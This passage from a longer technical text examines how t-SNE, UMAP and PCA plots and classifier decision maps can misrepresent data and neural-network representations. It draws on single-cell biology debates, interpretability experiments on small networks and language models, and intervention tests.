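False gaps also appear in data that nobody constructed to mislead. Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE on 500 two-dimensional points from two overlapping groups, and it separated the groups clearly. To see why, they kept the plot fixed and moved one extra point in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Its dot jumped between clusters when the point moved from 47% to 48% of the way. A point in the overlap has two good positions on the plot, one in each cluster, and every position between them is worse, so the plot shows ambiguous items as clear members of one group.

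The same thing happened with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Liu and colleagues recorded the network's representations of CIFAR-10 photographs and of texture images outside the ten classes. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars, although their representations were similar to those of both photographs and other textures. Someone using the plot to explain the network could easily conclude that it treats these textures as ordinary photographs.

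In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) shows that UMAP can split 100 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud into separate groups, and that new random samples give different plots. UMAP also divided genetic data from Puerto Ricans and African Americans into two clusters, with some members of each population in the other's cluster. PCA instead spread both populations along a continuum between Europeans and West Africans, which fits their mixed ancestry. De Bodt and colleagues found a similar effect in t-SNE and UMAP plots of human genomes, where a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two.

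### The dispute in single-cell biology

Single-cell biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and often use t-SNE or UMAP plots to look for cell types. Their debate over these plots is the most detailed one about what clusters and gaps can show.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how much of the original structure t-SNE and UMAP plots keep. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with those in the gene data, on a scale from 0 for identical lists to 1 for no overlap. The average was consistently above 0.7, which means that the two lists shared fewer than 14 cells on average. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the correlation between the rankings in the plot and in the data was at most 0.4.

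Gaps were misleading too. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two different methods. Both methods mixed the sets to a similar degree in the merged data, but in the UMAP plots, one seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. A biologist choosing between the methods by eye would have overestimated the difference.

In their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving distances as well as it could. They evaluated the result with two correlations, one for the distances between cell types and one for the spread within each type. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on these measures. They conclude that the usual plots are similarly arbitrary and "counter-productive for exploratory, biological analyses".

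Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant comparison and got the same results. They object that both measures test only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve, and add measures of neighbourhoods and clusters:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| How often neighbours in the plot have the same cell type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
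| Share of the ten nearest neighbours kept | 15–40% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score of the cell types in the plot | More than 0.3 higher | |

Both sides found that the plots lose most of each cell's nearest neighbours, and their figures largely agree, since keeping 40% of the neighbours corresponds to 0.75 on Chari and Pachter's scale. Lause and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because the cells that replace the lost neighbours usually come from close by and have the same cell type. That is enough for finding cell types, but not for identifying which individual cells are most alike.

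Lause and colleagues disagree more deeply with Bergam and colleagues about whether a plot should reproduce the original distances at all. Lause and colleagues found that the silhouette score was much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the gene data. They take this to suggest that distances between thousands of gene measurements are a poor guide, and that preserving them may even be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues call the same effect exaggeration. We can't tell from the plot alone whether it has made a faint signal from real cell types visible or made an accidental pattern look convincing.

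The labels don't settle the question either, because researchers had derived them by clustering the same data. Chari and Pachter point out that common software passes one list of neighbours to both the clustering and plotting programs, so agreement between their results is not independent evidence. Linderman and Steinerberger had raised a similar concern about checking t-SNE against spectral clustering, because t-SNE's early exaggeration behaves much like spectral clustering, which also groups items by their affinities.

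To avoid this circularity, Lause and colleagues simulated cells with known types. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, while PCA and the elephant did not. This is a good answer to the claim that t-SNE plots are as arbitrary as an elephant. But it only tests whether the methods show groups that exist, which we would expect from the positive theorems, and provides little evidence of how often they show groups that don't exist. The reply also addresses only the elephant argument, not the misleading UMAP plots of the pancreas cells.

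The 2025 review by de Bodt and colleagues covers the dispute within a wider survey. Its 21 authors include Kobak and UMAP co-creator McInnes, but neither Chari nor Pachter, so it isn't an agreement between the two sides. The review recommends using the plots to form hypotheses and testing these by other means. It warns that distances between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots don't indicate how far apart the clusters are in the data, and it accepts that a plot can suggest clusters that don't exist.

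Lause and colleagues agree with Chari and Pachter on much of this, including that nobody should use the two-dimensional positions for further calculations. Chari and Pachter would also replace the general-purpose plot with a direct calculation of whatever the biologist wants to know, such as how well two sets of cells have mixed. Lause and colleagues answer that a plot can reveal things nobody thought to calculate. In one of their examples, some of them noticed clusters of retracted papers in a plot of scientific abstracts. The examples show that such plots can lead to real discoveries, but not how many other clusters turned out to be false leads.

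## Does what a projection leaves out matter to the model's behaviour?

The dispute over cell plots was about how well a picture matches the data. With a model's internal representations, we can also test whether what the picture leaves out affects the model's output, because later layers compute the output from those representations. A projection that keeps 95% of the variance could still omit the part that determines the output, while one that loses most of the neighbourhoods could show everything that affects it.

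### Variance and importance

Researchers who explain a model by plotting the first principal components of a hidden layer usually assume that the directions with the most variance also matter most to the computation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) state this assumption explicitly to test it in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. PCA gives no reason to believe this assumption, because it uses only the representations and ignores the weights that the next layer applies to them.

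Suppose the output y is a weighted sum of uncorrelated components with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the next layer gives them the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=w_1^2\lambda_1+w_2^2\lambda_2+\dots$$

PCA ranks components only by their variance, λ. Suppose two components have variances of 100 and 1, and the output is the first plus 50 times the second. The output's variance is then 100 + 50² × 1 = 2,600. A plot of the first component alone would keep 99% of the variance in the representation but leave out the component that contributes 96% of the variance in the output. Whether trained networks behave like this is an empirical question.

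### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks for which they knew exactly what mattered. The input was a list of zeros and ones, and the network had to output two features of it. The easy feature was a copy of one input, A. The hard feature was the parity of four other inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

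$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

All the other inputs were noise. Parity is hard to learn because changing any one of the four inputs flips the answer, so any three of them give no information about the answer. In the main runs, the researchers repeated A in four places so that both features involved four inputs, but a single copy of A gave similar results.

By the end of training, the network got both features right on new inputs. Each feature determines one of the two outputs, so they matter equally to the network's behaviour. But in the last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. These figures come from *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiment.

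A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Inputs with different values of the hard feature are mixed within each cluster. Anyone who had only this plot would conclude that the network computes just the easy feature.

To measure the loss, the researchers kept only the layer's top few components and ran the rest of the network. With two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its answers for the hard feature were no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four. When they instead removed the top components, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

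They also checked that the network uses both features. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the typical activations with the feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference from the layer's activations. Shifting the activations along the easy feature's difference could flip the easy output for every test input without changing any hard output. Shifting them along the hard feature's difference flipped the hard outputs without changing the easy ones, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, as expected if its two groups are closer together.

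Two dimensions would have been enough for this layer. The network has only two outputs, and each is a weighted sum of the 64 activations followed by a yes-or-no decision. Plotting these two sums against each other would separate all four combinations of the features. *Representation biases* similarly notes that all but two dimensions of the layer must be irrelevant to behaviour. The PCA plot fails because it uses the wrong plane, which is a different problem from the geometric limits on flat pictures. The right plane would explain little, though, since it shows hardly more than the network's answers. It also has no simple equivalent in earlier layers, or in a language model with tens of thousands of possible output tokens.

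t-SNE did better than PCA at first. With one easy feature, its plot separated the inputs by both features, probably because it depends on close neighbours more than on overall variance. The researchers then trained networks on the hard feature and up to four easy ones. With four easy features there are 16 combinations of easy values, and the hard feature splits each of them in two. In the t-SNE plot of that network, it would have been difficult to notice most of these splits without the labels.

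In the PCA plots, the hard feature appeared on the third component when there was one easy feature, and each additional easy feature moved it one component higher. This doesn't quite match the earlier test, in which three components were not enough, perhaps because the results came from different trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a realistic model with hundreds of features, some complex but important ones would not show up in any typical plot. This is an extrapolation, but the trend in their small networks supports it.

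### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

This is partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap in variance between the two features narrowed but didn't close. The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving.

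The other part of the explanation is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To decide whether exactly one of X and Y is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it can check separately for X without Y and for Y without X. These methods need different intermediate results, so the variance associated with the hard feature is spread over more directions. In networks that had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished when the researchers counted the variance of every pattern of the relevant inputs.

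Besides difficulty, a feature's frequency and position influenced how much variance it took up. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network got both right. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that came earlier in the output tended to take up more.

The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. When the researchers switched off random neurons during training, some training methods slightly favoured the hard feature. In one common type of image network, shape took up more variance than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. We therefore can't correct a plot by assuming that whatever it omits is complicated.

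### Brackets and code

Friedman and colleagues asked whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets.

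Transformers use attention heads to retrieve information from earlier positions. In each head, every position has a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and the model takes more from an earlier position when its key better matches the current position's query. In the bracket model, the first head helps calculate the nesting depth, and the second finds the latest unmatched opening bracket at that depth. Much of this was visible in plots of the keys and queries, which were arranged by depth and resembled a human-written algorithm for the same task.

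The plots were informative but showed only a few of the 32 dimensions of each key and query. To test the effect of the remaining dimensions, Friedman and colleagues used singular value decomposition to project the second head's keys and queries onto a few dimensions, then ran the model with these simplified versions.

The four-dimensional version of the model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions when the test strings had familiar structures with different bracket types. For example, ([]) and {()} have the same structure because both open two brackets and then close them. On unfamiliar structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often gave different answers. The familiar strings had at most 30 brackets and were much shorter than the training strings, so the researchers tested short and long unfamiliar strings separately. The simplified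 models did worse on both.

The simplified head's errors suggest what the projection lost. The head tended to pick a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions. The strongest directions in the keys and queries encode whether the depth is odd or even, which is enough to find the right bracket in easy strings. The exact depth depends more on weaker directions. On strings nested more than ten levels deep, the original model was correct about 75% of the time. An eight-dimensional version made similar mistakes at shallow depths but also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

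A simplified model can also do better than the original. In another test, the researchers kept all the dimensions but made the head take information only from the best-matching position, instead of spreading its attention over several. This version closely matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who used the simplified head to predict how the model handles deep nesting would have overestimated the model's accuracy.

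The researchers repeated the dimension test on transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. They tested these on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each head had keys and queries of 64 numbers, and they simplified one head at a time. The simplified models' predictions consistently matched the originals' more often on Java than on the languages not used in training. There was no such gap for Java code with deeper nesting.

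The largest gap came from a head that helps copy words from earlier in the text, such as variable names. Among repeated words that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model with 16 dimensions agreed with it on 75% in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The gap was much smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which the model can probably predict from the characters just before them.

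Choosing the dimensions from more varied data might help, because the researchers calculated them from training examples, which would hardly vary along directions needed only for deeper nesting. But if a feature is weak everywhere, like parity in the other experiment, adding data may not be enough. Simplification also doesn't always cause extra errors. In a further test, on translating commands such as "turn thrice" into actions, it caused none when a verb appeared in new combinations, and only a few when the sequences became longer.

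### Larger language models

Both of these earlier studies used small networks built for the experiments. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports a similar test on a general-purpose language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After the third of its main blocks, two of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. Salfati projected the representations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their first principal components and measured the model's perplexity on new text. Perplexity here is an effective number of next tokens, rather than of neighbours as in t-SNE, so a value of 47 is about as bad as choosing evenly among 47 tokens.

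| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even when the projections kept 99.9% of the variance, perplexity tripled. Projecting several blocks makes the result worse because later blocks receive inputs unlike those in training, so the test exaggerates the effect of a single projection. Still, a picture that keeps only two components would omit far more than any projection in this table.

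Salfati also looked at Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The 128 directions with the most variance in a middle block overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions that best matched the final block's output. Two random sets of 128 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by roughly 3%. However, the method for finding the matching directions ignores their variance, so some of the mismatch comes from the method itself.

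The projection test is better evidence than Salfati's argument about sensitivity, which doesn't work. Small disturbances of equal size had about the same effect on GPT-2's predictions whichever component they were added to. Salfati defines importance as variance times sensitivity and concludes that importance is spread broadly over all the dimensions. But if sensitivity is about the same everywhere, importance is about as concentrated as variance.

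In some language models, a large share of the variance has little to do with what the text means. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, the first component holds 5% of the variance at the input stage, about 93% in the middle layers and 6% after the final normalization, which rescales each representation. In untrained versions of the model, the share stays at about 4–5% throughout.

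Lee (2026) shows in *When Language Describes the Impossible* that such a component can mostly reflect vector length. In layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, the first component held 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with vector length. When Lee rescaled all the vectors to the same length, its share fell to 26.1%. A PCA plot of the original vectors is therefore mostly a plot of their lengths. Because transformers normally rescale a representation before the next layer uses it, much of this variance has little direct influence on the computation.

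This may also explain some of Salfati's results. If most of the variance in GPT-2 comes from vector length, then 95% of it could include only a small part of what distinguishes one text from another. A high share of variance on two components also doesn't imply a low intrinsic dimension, because one direction with very high variance can dominate the total while the representations vary in many other ways.

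Lee used Gemma to study 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or unclear. PCA plots at four depths showed no clean clusters for these categories, but a simple linear classifier could distinguish coherent statements from the rest at layer 18 with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used only the length or the wording of the statements reached at most 0.54. The representations therefore contained information about coherence that was hard to see in the plots. Lee didn't alter this information to see whether Gemma's behaviour changed, so it is unknown whether the model uses it. The sample is also small, and every coherent statement was a control written to accompany an incoherent one, so the classifier may have picked up some other difference between the two groups.

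*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) instead chooses features for their connection with a task, then measures how much of the variance they account for. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name. The ten features with the largest activations accounted for 84% of the variance, whereas the ten most selective for names accounted for 21%. The fifteen features that the researchers interpreted as carrying information about the names together accounted for 31%. Ranking by variance would have produced a different list. The other 69% of the variance might also contain information about the names, in a form that this method doesn't reveal.

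### The case for partial understanding

*Representation biases* concludes from the easy and hard features that analysing representations can provide some understanding, but that a complete account is much harder to reach. The plot of the first two components correctly showed the easy feature, which does control one of the outputs. When networks have similar representations, it is often because they share some of their computations.

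Variance can also affect what new models learn from a network's representations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished network's representations, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A plot of the directions with the most variance could help predict what another system will learn from the same representations, even if it is a poor guide to what the original network can do.

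Researchers across a whole field may study what is easiest to see. *Representation biases* compares this to the streetlight effect, in which someone searches for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. The problem gets worse if the features that are easiest to detect are also the simplest to interpret, because each success then seems to confirm that networks are simple. Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve this, since most of the directions in a layer may be noise.

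The paper's most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with data without decrypting them. Every intermediate result is encrypted too, so a system can compute correctly while its internal states have no pattern an outsider could recognise. This shows that useful computation doesn't require readable representations. The example is weak evidence about trained networks, however, because such calculations are too slow for many practical uses. The paper suggests that the need for efficiency may push networks towards simpler representations.

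If two groups of inputs are far apart on a PCA plot, the representation distinguishes them, because PCA can't make two points farther apart than they are in the original space. If the groups overlap, the representation may still distinguish them in a direction that the plot omits. A plot can therefore support the claim that a layer contains certain information, but it is very poor evidence that the layer contains nothing else.

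### A fin made of spaces

Some pictures have led researchers to structure they weren't looking for. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each token in its context, they calculated one number per head, called a susceptibility, and plotted these numbers instead of the model's activations. They calculated it by making small random changes to the head's weights and measuring whether changes that made the model worse overall also made it worse at predicting that token. A negative value indicates that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value indicates that it hinders the prediction.

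This gave 16 numbers for each of 260,000 tokens, which the researchers projected with UMAP. The result was a long, snake-like shape with different kinds of token in different parts. A fin on its side consisted of spaces and line breaks that came after other spaces or line breaks. Tokens farther out on the fin had more spaces or line breaks before them on average.

The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, even though they hold 98.4% of the variance. The same tokens sit in a dense cluster in the middle of the others. The researchers infer that the information that sets them apart is in the fourth and later components, the largest of which holds only 0.33% of the variance. The hard feature presents the same problem, but here a method based on neighbours reveals what PCA omits.

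UMAP can also show groups that aren't in the data, so Wang, Baker and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that didn't appear every time. They also trained the model four times from different starting points, and the fin appeared every time, although it developed differently in some runs. Finally, they averaged the susceptibilities directly and found that these change with the number of preceding spaces. This check is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on a projection.

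The UMAP pictures also agree with earlier findings about roughly when in training this model develops a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. Over that period, the snake thickens as tokens from repeated sequences move to one side.

The fin suggests that the model has a mechanism for counting spaces, but the study doesn't establish this or fully explain how such a mechanism would work. Susceptibilities are closer to behaviour than activations are, because they come from changing the model's weights, but nobody has disabled the supposed counter to test whether the model can still count spaces. The fin may also depend on this model's way of dividing text into tokens, which produces many separate spaces, and the method remains untested on large models.

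### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models use the structure visible in a plot. They first applied sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many separate features, and grouped features that pointed in similar directions. They then used PCA to plot the part of the representation that each group accounts for. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

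The circles were usually clearest on the second and third components of their group. The first component mostly reflected how strongly the features were active, so the usual plot of the first two would have shown the circles less clearly.

A circle would be a natural shape for calculating with weekdays, because Monday follows Sunday. The researchers tested this with 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. The last row of the table gives the number of right answers expected from guessing.

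| Model | Weekdays (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

Projections of GPT-2's representations show neat circles, but the model can't answer the arithmetic questions. The circles may serve some other purpose, or none. Nobody could have predicted from the pictures alone which models can answer them.

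To find out whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved days around it. They numbered the days and gave day α the coordinates

$$\text{circle}(\alpha)=\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

They then fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the model's representation of the day to these two coordinates, which identified the plane containing the circle. In the question about Monday, for example, they could move the representation to Thursday's place on the circle and replace everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle to calculate, its answer should shift from Wednesday towards Saturday.

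The answers did shift. In the early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the layer's entire representation of the day with one from a question about the other day. It usually had more effect than replacing only the five components. The researchers also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

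The plane in this test came from a map fitted to the questions, so it was not exactly the plane in the original picture, which a sparse autoencoder had found. The researchers therefore repeated the test in layer 8 of Mistral with the picture's plane. The average shift towards the new answer was 2.01 on their scale, compared with 2.58 for the fitted map. However, the picture's plane worked better when they applied both planes to layer 6. It gave a shift of 2.32, while the map fitted to layer 8 gave practically none.

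The circle can stay visible after the model has finished using it, so seeing it in a plot does not prove that it affects the answer at that layer. Between layers 15 and 17, the model copies the information about the day to the last token of the question. After that, moving the original day around its circle has much less effect on the answer, but the circle is still clearly visible in Mistral's layer 30.

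### Testing a picture by intervention

A picture of representations can show that their positions correlate with some property of the input, such as the day. It can't show that later layers use those positions, because it would look the same if they ignored them. An intervention changes the representation but not the input, so any change in the output must come from the altered part. The evidence that Mistral uses its circle therefore comes from the intervention, while the picture helps researchers choose where to intervene.

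With a linear projection such as PCA, the test is straightforward because the picture corresponds to an actual plane in the original space. Let h be a representation, $\bar h$ the average representation, and P the operation that keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the plane. There are three basic changes one can make:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{keep only the plane:}\quad & h'=\bar h+P(h-\bar h)\\
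\text{remove the plane:}\quad & h'=h-P(h-\bar h)\\
\text{move along a direction } v\text{:}\quad & h'=h+c\,v
\end{aligned}$$

If the model still behaves normally when everything outside the plotted plane is removed, the plot contains enough information for that behaviour. Removing the plane instead tests whether the model can do without it, and moving along a direction in the plane tests whether a particular difference in the plot has the expected effect. In the network with the easy and hard features, keeping only the first two components preserved one output and destroyed the other, so the PCA plot is faithful for only one of them.

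t-SNE and UMAP plots don't correspond to a plane, so moving a dot has no defined effect on the model. One way round this is to select two groups in the plot, calculate the difference between their average representations in the original space, and use that difference as v. The test then concerns the groups, and the shape of the plot and the gaps in it remain untested.

Interventions can also mislead, because an altered representation may be out of distribution. When Salfati replaced blocks of a model with linear approximations, the fit of successive approximations fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over five blocks, partly because the earlier replacements had changed the later blocks' inputs. If a model fails after a projection, the missing part may have carried information, or the model may have received an input unlike any it had seen. If the model keeps working, the evidence is clearer, but only for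 the kinds of input tested. The four-dimensional bracket model kept working on familiar structures but failed on new ones.

A successful intervention also doesn't rule out other mechanisms. *Representation biases* points out that a strong change to one feature can drown out the contribution of another, so that the first appears to be the only cause. Researchers also tend to intervene on features that PCA or a similar analysis has already shown them, and they may never test the ones it left out. The paper recommends starting from a full description of the model's behaviour and checking which parts of it the known features can change. In the small network, this check would have revealed the gap at once, because shifting the easy feature never changes the answer about parity.

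## Can a classifier's decisions be drawn as a flat map?

Most positions in a t-SNE or UMAP plot don't correspond to any input. An inverse projection assigns a full list of input values to every position, so anyone can run the model there. If the model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, colouring each position by its predicted class produces a decision map.

Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, describe how to make one:

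1. Train the classifier.
2. Project the data onto a plane, for example with UMAP.
3. Fit an inverse projection to the data and their dots.
4. Lay a grid of pixels over the plot.
5. Send each pixel back to the original space, which gives it an input of its own.
6. Run the classifier on that input and give the pixel the colour of the resulting class.

With f for the classifier and g for the inverse projection, the colour of pixel p is

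$$\text{colour}(p)=f\big(g(p)\big)$$

For handwritten digits, g turns the two coordinates of a pixel on the map into 784 numbers, which make a new image. If the classifier labels this image as a 4, the pixel gets the colour for 4. Many maps also use brightness to show how confident the classifier is.

Users hope to see which regions belong to which class and where the borders run. Telea writes in *Beyond the Third Dimension* that such a map could help engineers find where a classifier needs more training data and where it is likely to make mistakes. The borders may also show which classes the classifier confuses. When Wang, Machado and Telea mapped recordings of people's movements from phone sensors, some of the misclassified recordings lay along the border between two static activities, which are harder to tell apart than different kinds of walking.

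### How inverse projections work

A projection usually has no exact inverse. In the earlier example of school marks, two pupils with swapped marks in algebra and geometry shared a dot, and an inverse projection can return only one list of marks for that dot. Most pixels have no data item at all, so the program has to estimate what would belong there. The main methods do this in different ways:

- NNInv trains a neural network to take the two coordinates of a dot and output the original item.
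- SSNP trains two networks together, one to reduce each item to two numbers and one to rebuild the item from them.
- RBF blends the data items smoothly and returns each of them exactly at its own dot.
- iLAMP fits a separate linear formula to the nearby items at each position.
- iMDS reverses multidimensional scaling by using the distances to randomly chosen items.
- DeepView uses a modified version of UMAP in both directions, with distances that depend partly on the classifier.

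Methods such as NNInv try to make the rebuilt items as close as possible to the originals. If $y_i$ is the dot for item $x_i$, they minimise a total error of the form

$$\sum_i\lVert g(y_i)-x_i\rVert$$

This sum covers only the data items. For the rest of the map, there is no right answer to compare with.

Whatever the method, g has only two numbers to work with, u and v. If g is smooth, a small step on the page changes its output by approximately

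$$g(u+du,\,v+dv)-g(u,v)\approx du\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial u}+dv\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial v}$$

The two derivatives are fixed directions in the original space, and the step can only combine them. The map's pixels therefore correspond to points on a two-dimensional surface in that space, which may be curved. At any point on this surface, an image with 784 numbers could also change in 782 directions that the map doesn't cover.

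This argument depends on smoothness. Wang and Telea point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* that mathematicians have known since 1890 of continuous curves that fill a square, and similar constructions could in principle let a plane fill a higher-dimensional space. Such a map would be barely readable, and its pixel count would still limit how many inputs it could test. A map of 500 by 500 pixels tests 250,000 inputs, too few to try every combination of two values per dimension in 18 dimensions.

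### A map with only one colour

Suppose each item has three measurements, x, y and z. In the data, x and y range from 0 to 10, while z is always within 0.1 of zero. The classifier labels an item "yes" if z is greater than 0.5 and "no" otherwise. PCA drops z, because it hardly varies, and plots x against y. For every pixel, the inverse projection returns a point very close to (x, y, 0). The classifier labels all these points "no", so the whole map is one colour.

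Every pixel is correct, and so is the colour under every data item. But a user could easily conclude that the classifier always outputs no, or that small changes don't affect its output. At (3, 7, 0), raising z by 0.51, only about a twentieth of the range of x, changes the output. A cross-section of x and z, with y fixed at 7, would show two colours with a straight border between them.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose there are no data in the middle of the plot, where x and y are both between 4 and 6. An inverse projection could fit all the items perfectly and still bulge upwards in this gap. If the bulge reached z = 0.6, the map would show an island of yes in the middle, even though the classifier had not changed.

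A flat map can show a border and still misrepresent how far items are from it. If the classifier instead outputs yes when z + 0.1x is greater than 0.5, the map has a border at x = 5. An item at x = 2 appears to be 3 units from the border, but raising its z by just over 0.3 moves it across the real border.

### How the methods compare

Wang, Machado and Telea compared DeepView, SSNP and a combination of UMAP and NNInv. They tested them on phone-sensor recordings, digits, pictures of clothing and news reports, with four types of classifier. No method was best throughout. NNInv did best on the digits but failed on the news reports, each represented by 5,000 numbers. DeepView did best on the news reports, but it was up to a thousand times slower than the other two methods.

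Some of the NNInv maps had islands of colour with no data in them, and the researchers couldn't tell from the maps whether these islands reflected the classifier or only the mapping method. Pixels that were equally close to a data item on the map could stand for inputs at very different distances from it. The researchers also ran a test with six clusters in three dimensions, in which they plotted the inputs behind all the pixels. For each method, these inputs formed a surface that connected the clusters.

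Wang and Telea then used three measurements of iris flowers, so that they could draw the surfaces together with the real borders of six classifiers. They found that a border on a decision map is only the line where the surface cuts through the real border, so the map can leave out important parts. For example, a decision tree had two separate regions for one class, but only the NNInv map showed both. Their later study, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, tested all six inverse projections, and none of the maps showed both regions. This study paired NNInv with MDS, which may explain the difference.

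The later study also found that DeepView and iLAMP produce crumpled surfaces. Their maps had ragged or broken borders even for logistic regression, a classifier whose real border is flat.

When the data has more than three dimensions, nobody can draw the surface, so Wang and Telea estimated its intrinsic dimension. They took the 120 nearest neighbours of each point and counted the principal components that each held at least 1% of the variance. They first mapped the data items to the plane and back. If this lost no information, the intrinsic dimension would stay the same.

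| | Artificial clusters in 30 dimensions | Phone sensors | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 29.0 | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| NNInv | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| SSNP | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| DeepView | 4.7 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| iMDS | 23.0 | 11.8 | 28.7 |

iMDS appears to come closest, but the digits it returned were noise. Its mean squared error on them was about 619,000, compared with 0.04 for NNInv. RBF and iLAMP are not in the table because they return every data item exactly.

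The researchers then measured the intrinsic dimension around every pixel. For NNInv and SSNP it was 2 almost everywhere. For DeepView, RBF and iLAMP it was higher near the data items and about 2 elsewhere, except that iLAMP also had high values in some areas away from the data. When the researchers zoomed in on one of these areas, the value fell to almost 2. Only two of the five data sets were real, but the result doesn't depend much on the choice of data because it also follows from the smoothness of the methods.

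Wang and Telea assessed smoothness by how far the input moves in the original space between adjacent pixels. NNInv and SSNP were smooth except near the borders between classes, and RBF was smooth except near the data items. iLAMP had sharp creases along lines between neighbouring items. The smoothest surfaces did not pass very close to all the data, while DeepView and iLAMP stayed close to the data but were less smooth. They recommend NNInv, SSNP or RBF with UMAP. This is sensible because a ragged border on a smooth surface is more likely to come from the classifier than from the mapping method.

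A decision map can also be wrong about the data items themselves. Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, trained a network that correctly read 95.3% of the digits in photographs of house numbers. In a map they made with t-SNE and NNInv, only 25.3% of the images lay in the zone for the network's answer. The map was broken into small fragments, which made the network look far worse than it was.

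The researchers improved the map by projecting each image's Shapley values (the credits that SHAP shows as bars) instead of its pixels. Images that the network treats alike then tend to lie close together. This raised the map's accuracy to 85.4%, although calculating the Shapley values took about 21 hours. However, on photographs of aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships, the ordinary map was only 49.4% accurate, and the new one was worse, at 44.4%.

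For these four classes, the inverse projection produced images that did not resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is not a problem, because the map is supposed to show the classifier's behaviour and not the data. This defence is weak if the map is meant to explain ordinary decisions, because the classifier's response to an unrecognisable blur may have little to do with how it treats real photographs.

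### Moving the surface

One surface can't cover the space, so *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets users move the surface. LCIP calculates 16 extra numbers for each data item to capture what the projection lost, and its inverse projection uses both these numbers and the position on the page. With t-SNE and handwritten digits, the position mainly controls which digit appears, and the extra numbers control the handwriting style.

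The user picks a place s on the map and a data item t as a target, then moves a slider α to pull the surface towards the target:

$$g(p)=D\big(p,\;c_p+\alpha\,K(p,s)\,(c_t-c_s)\big)$$

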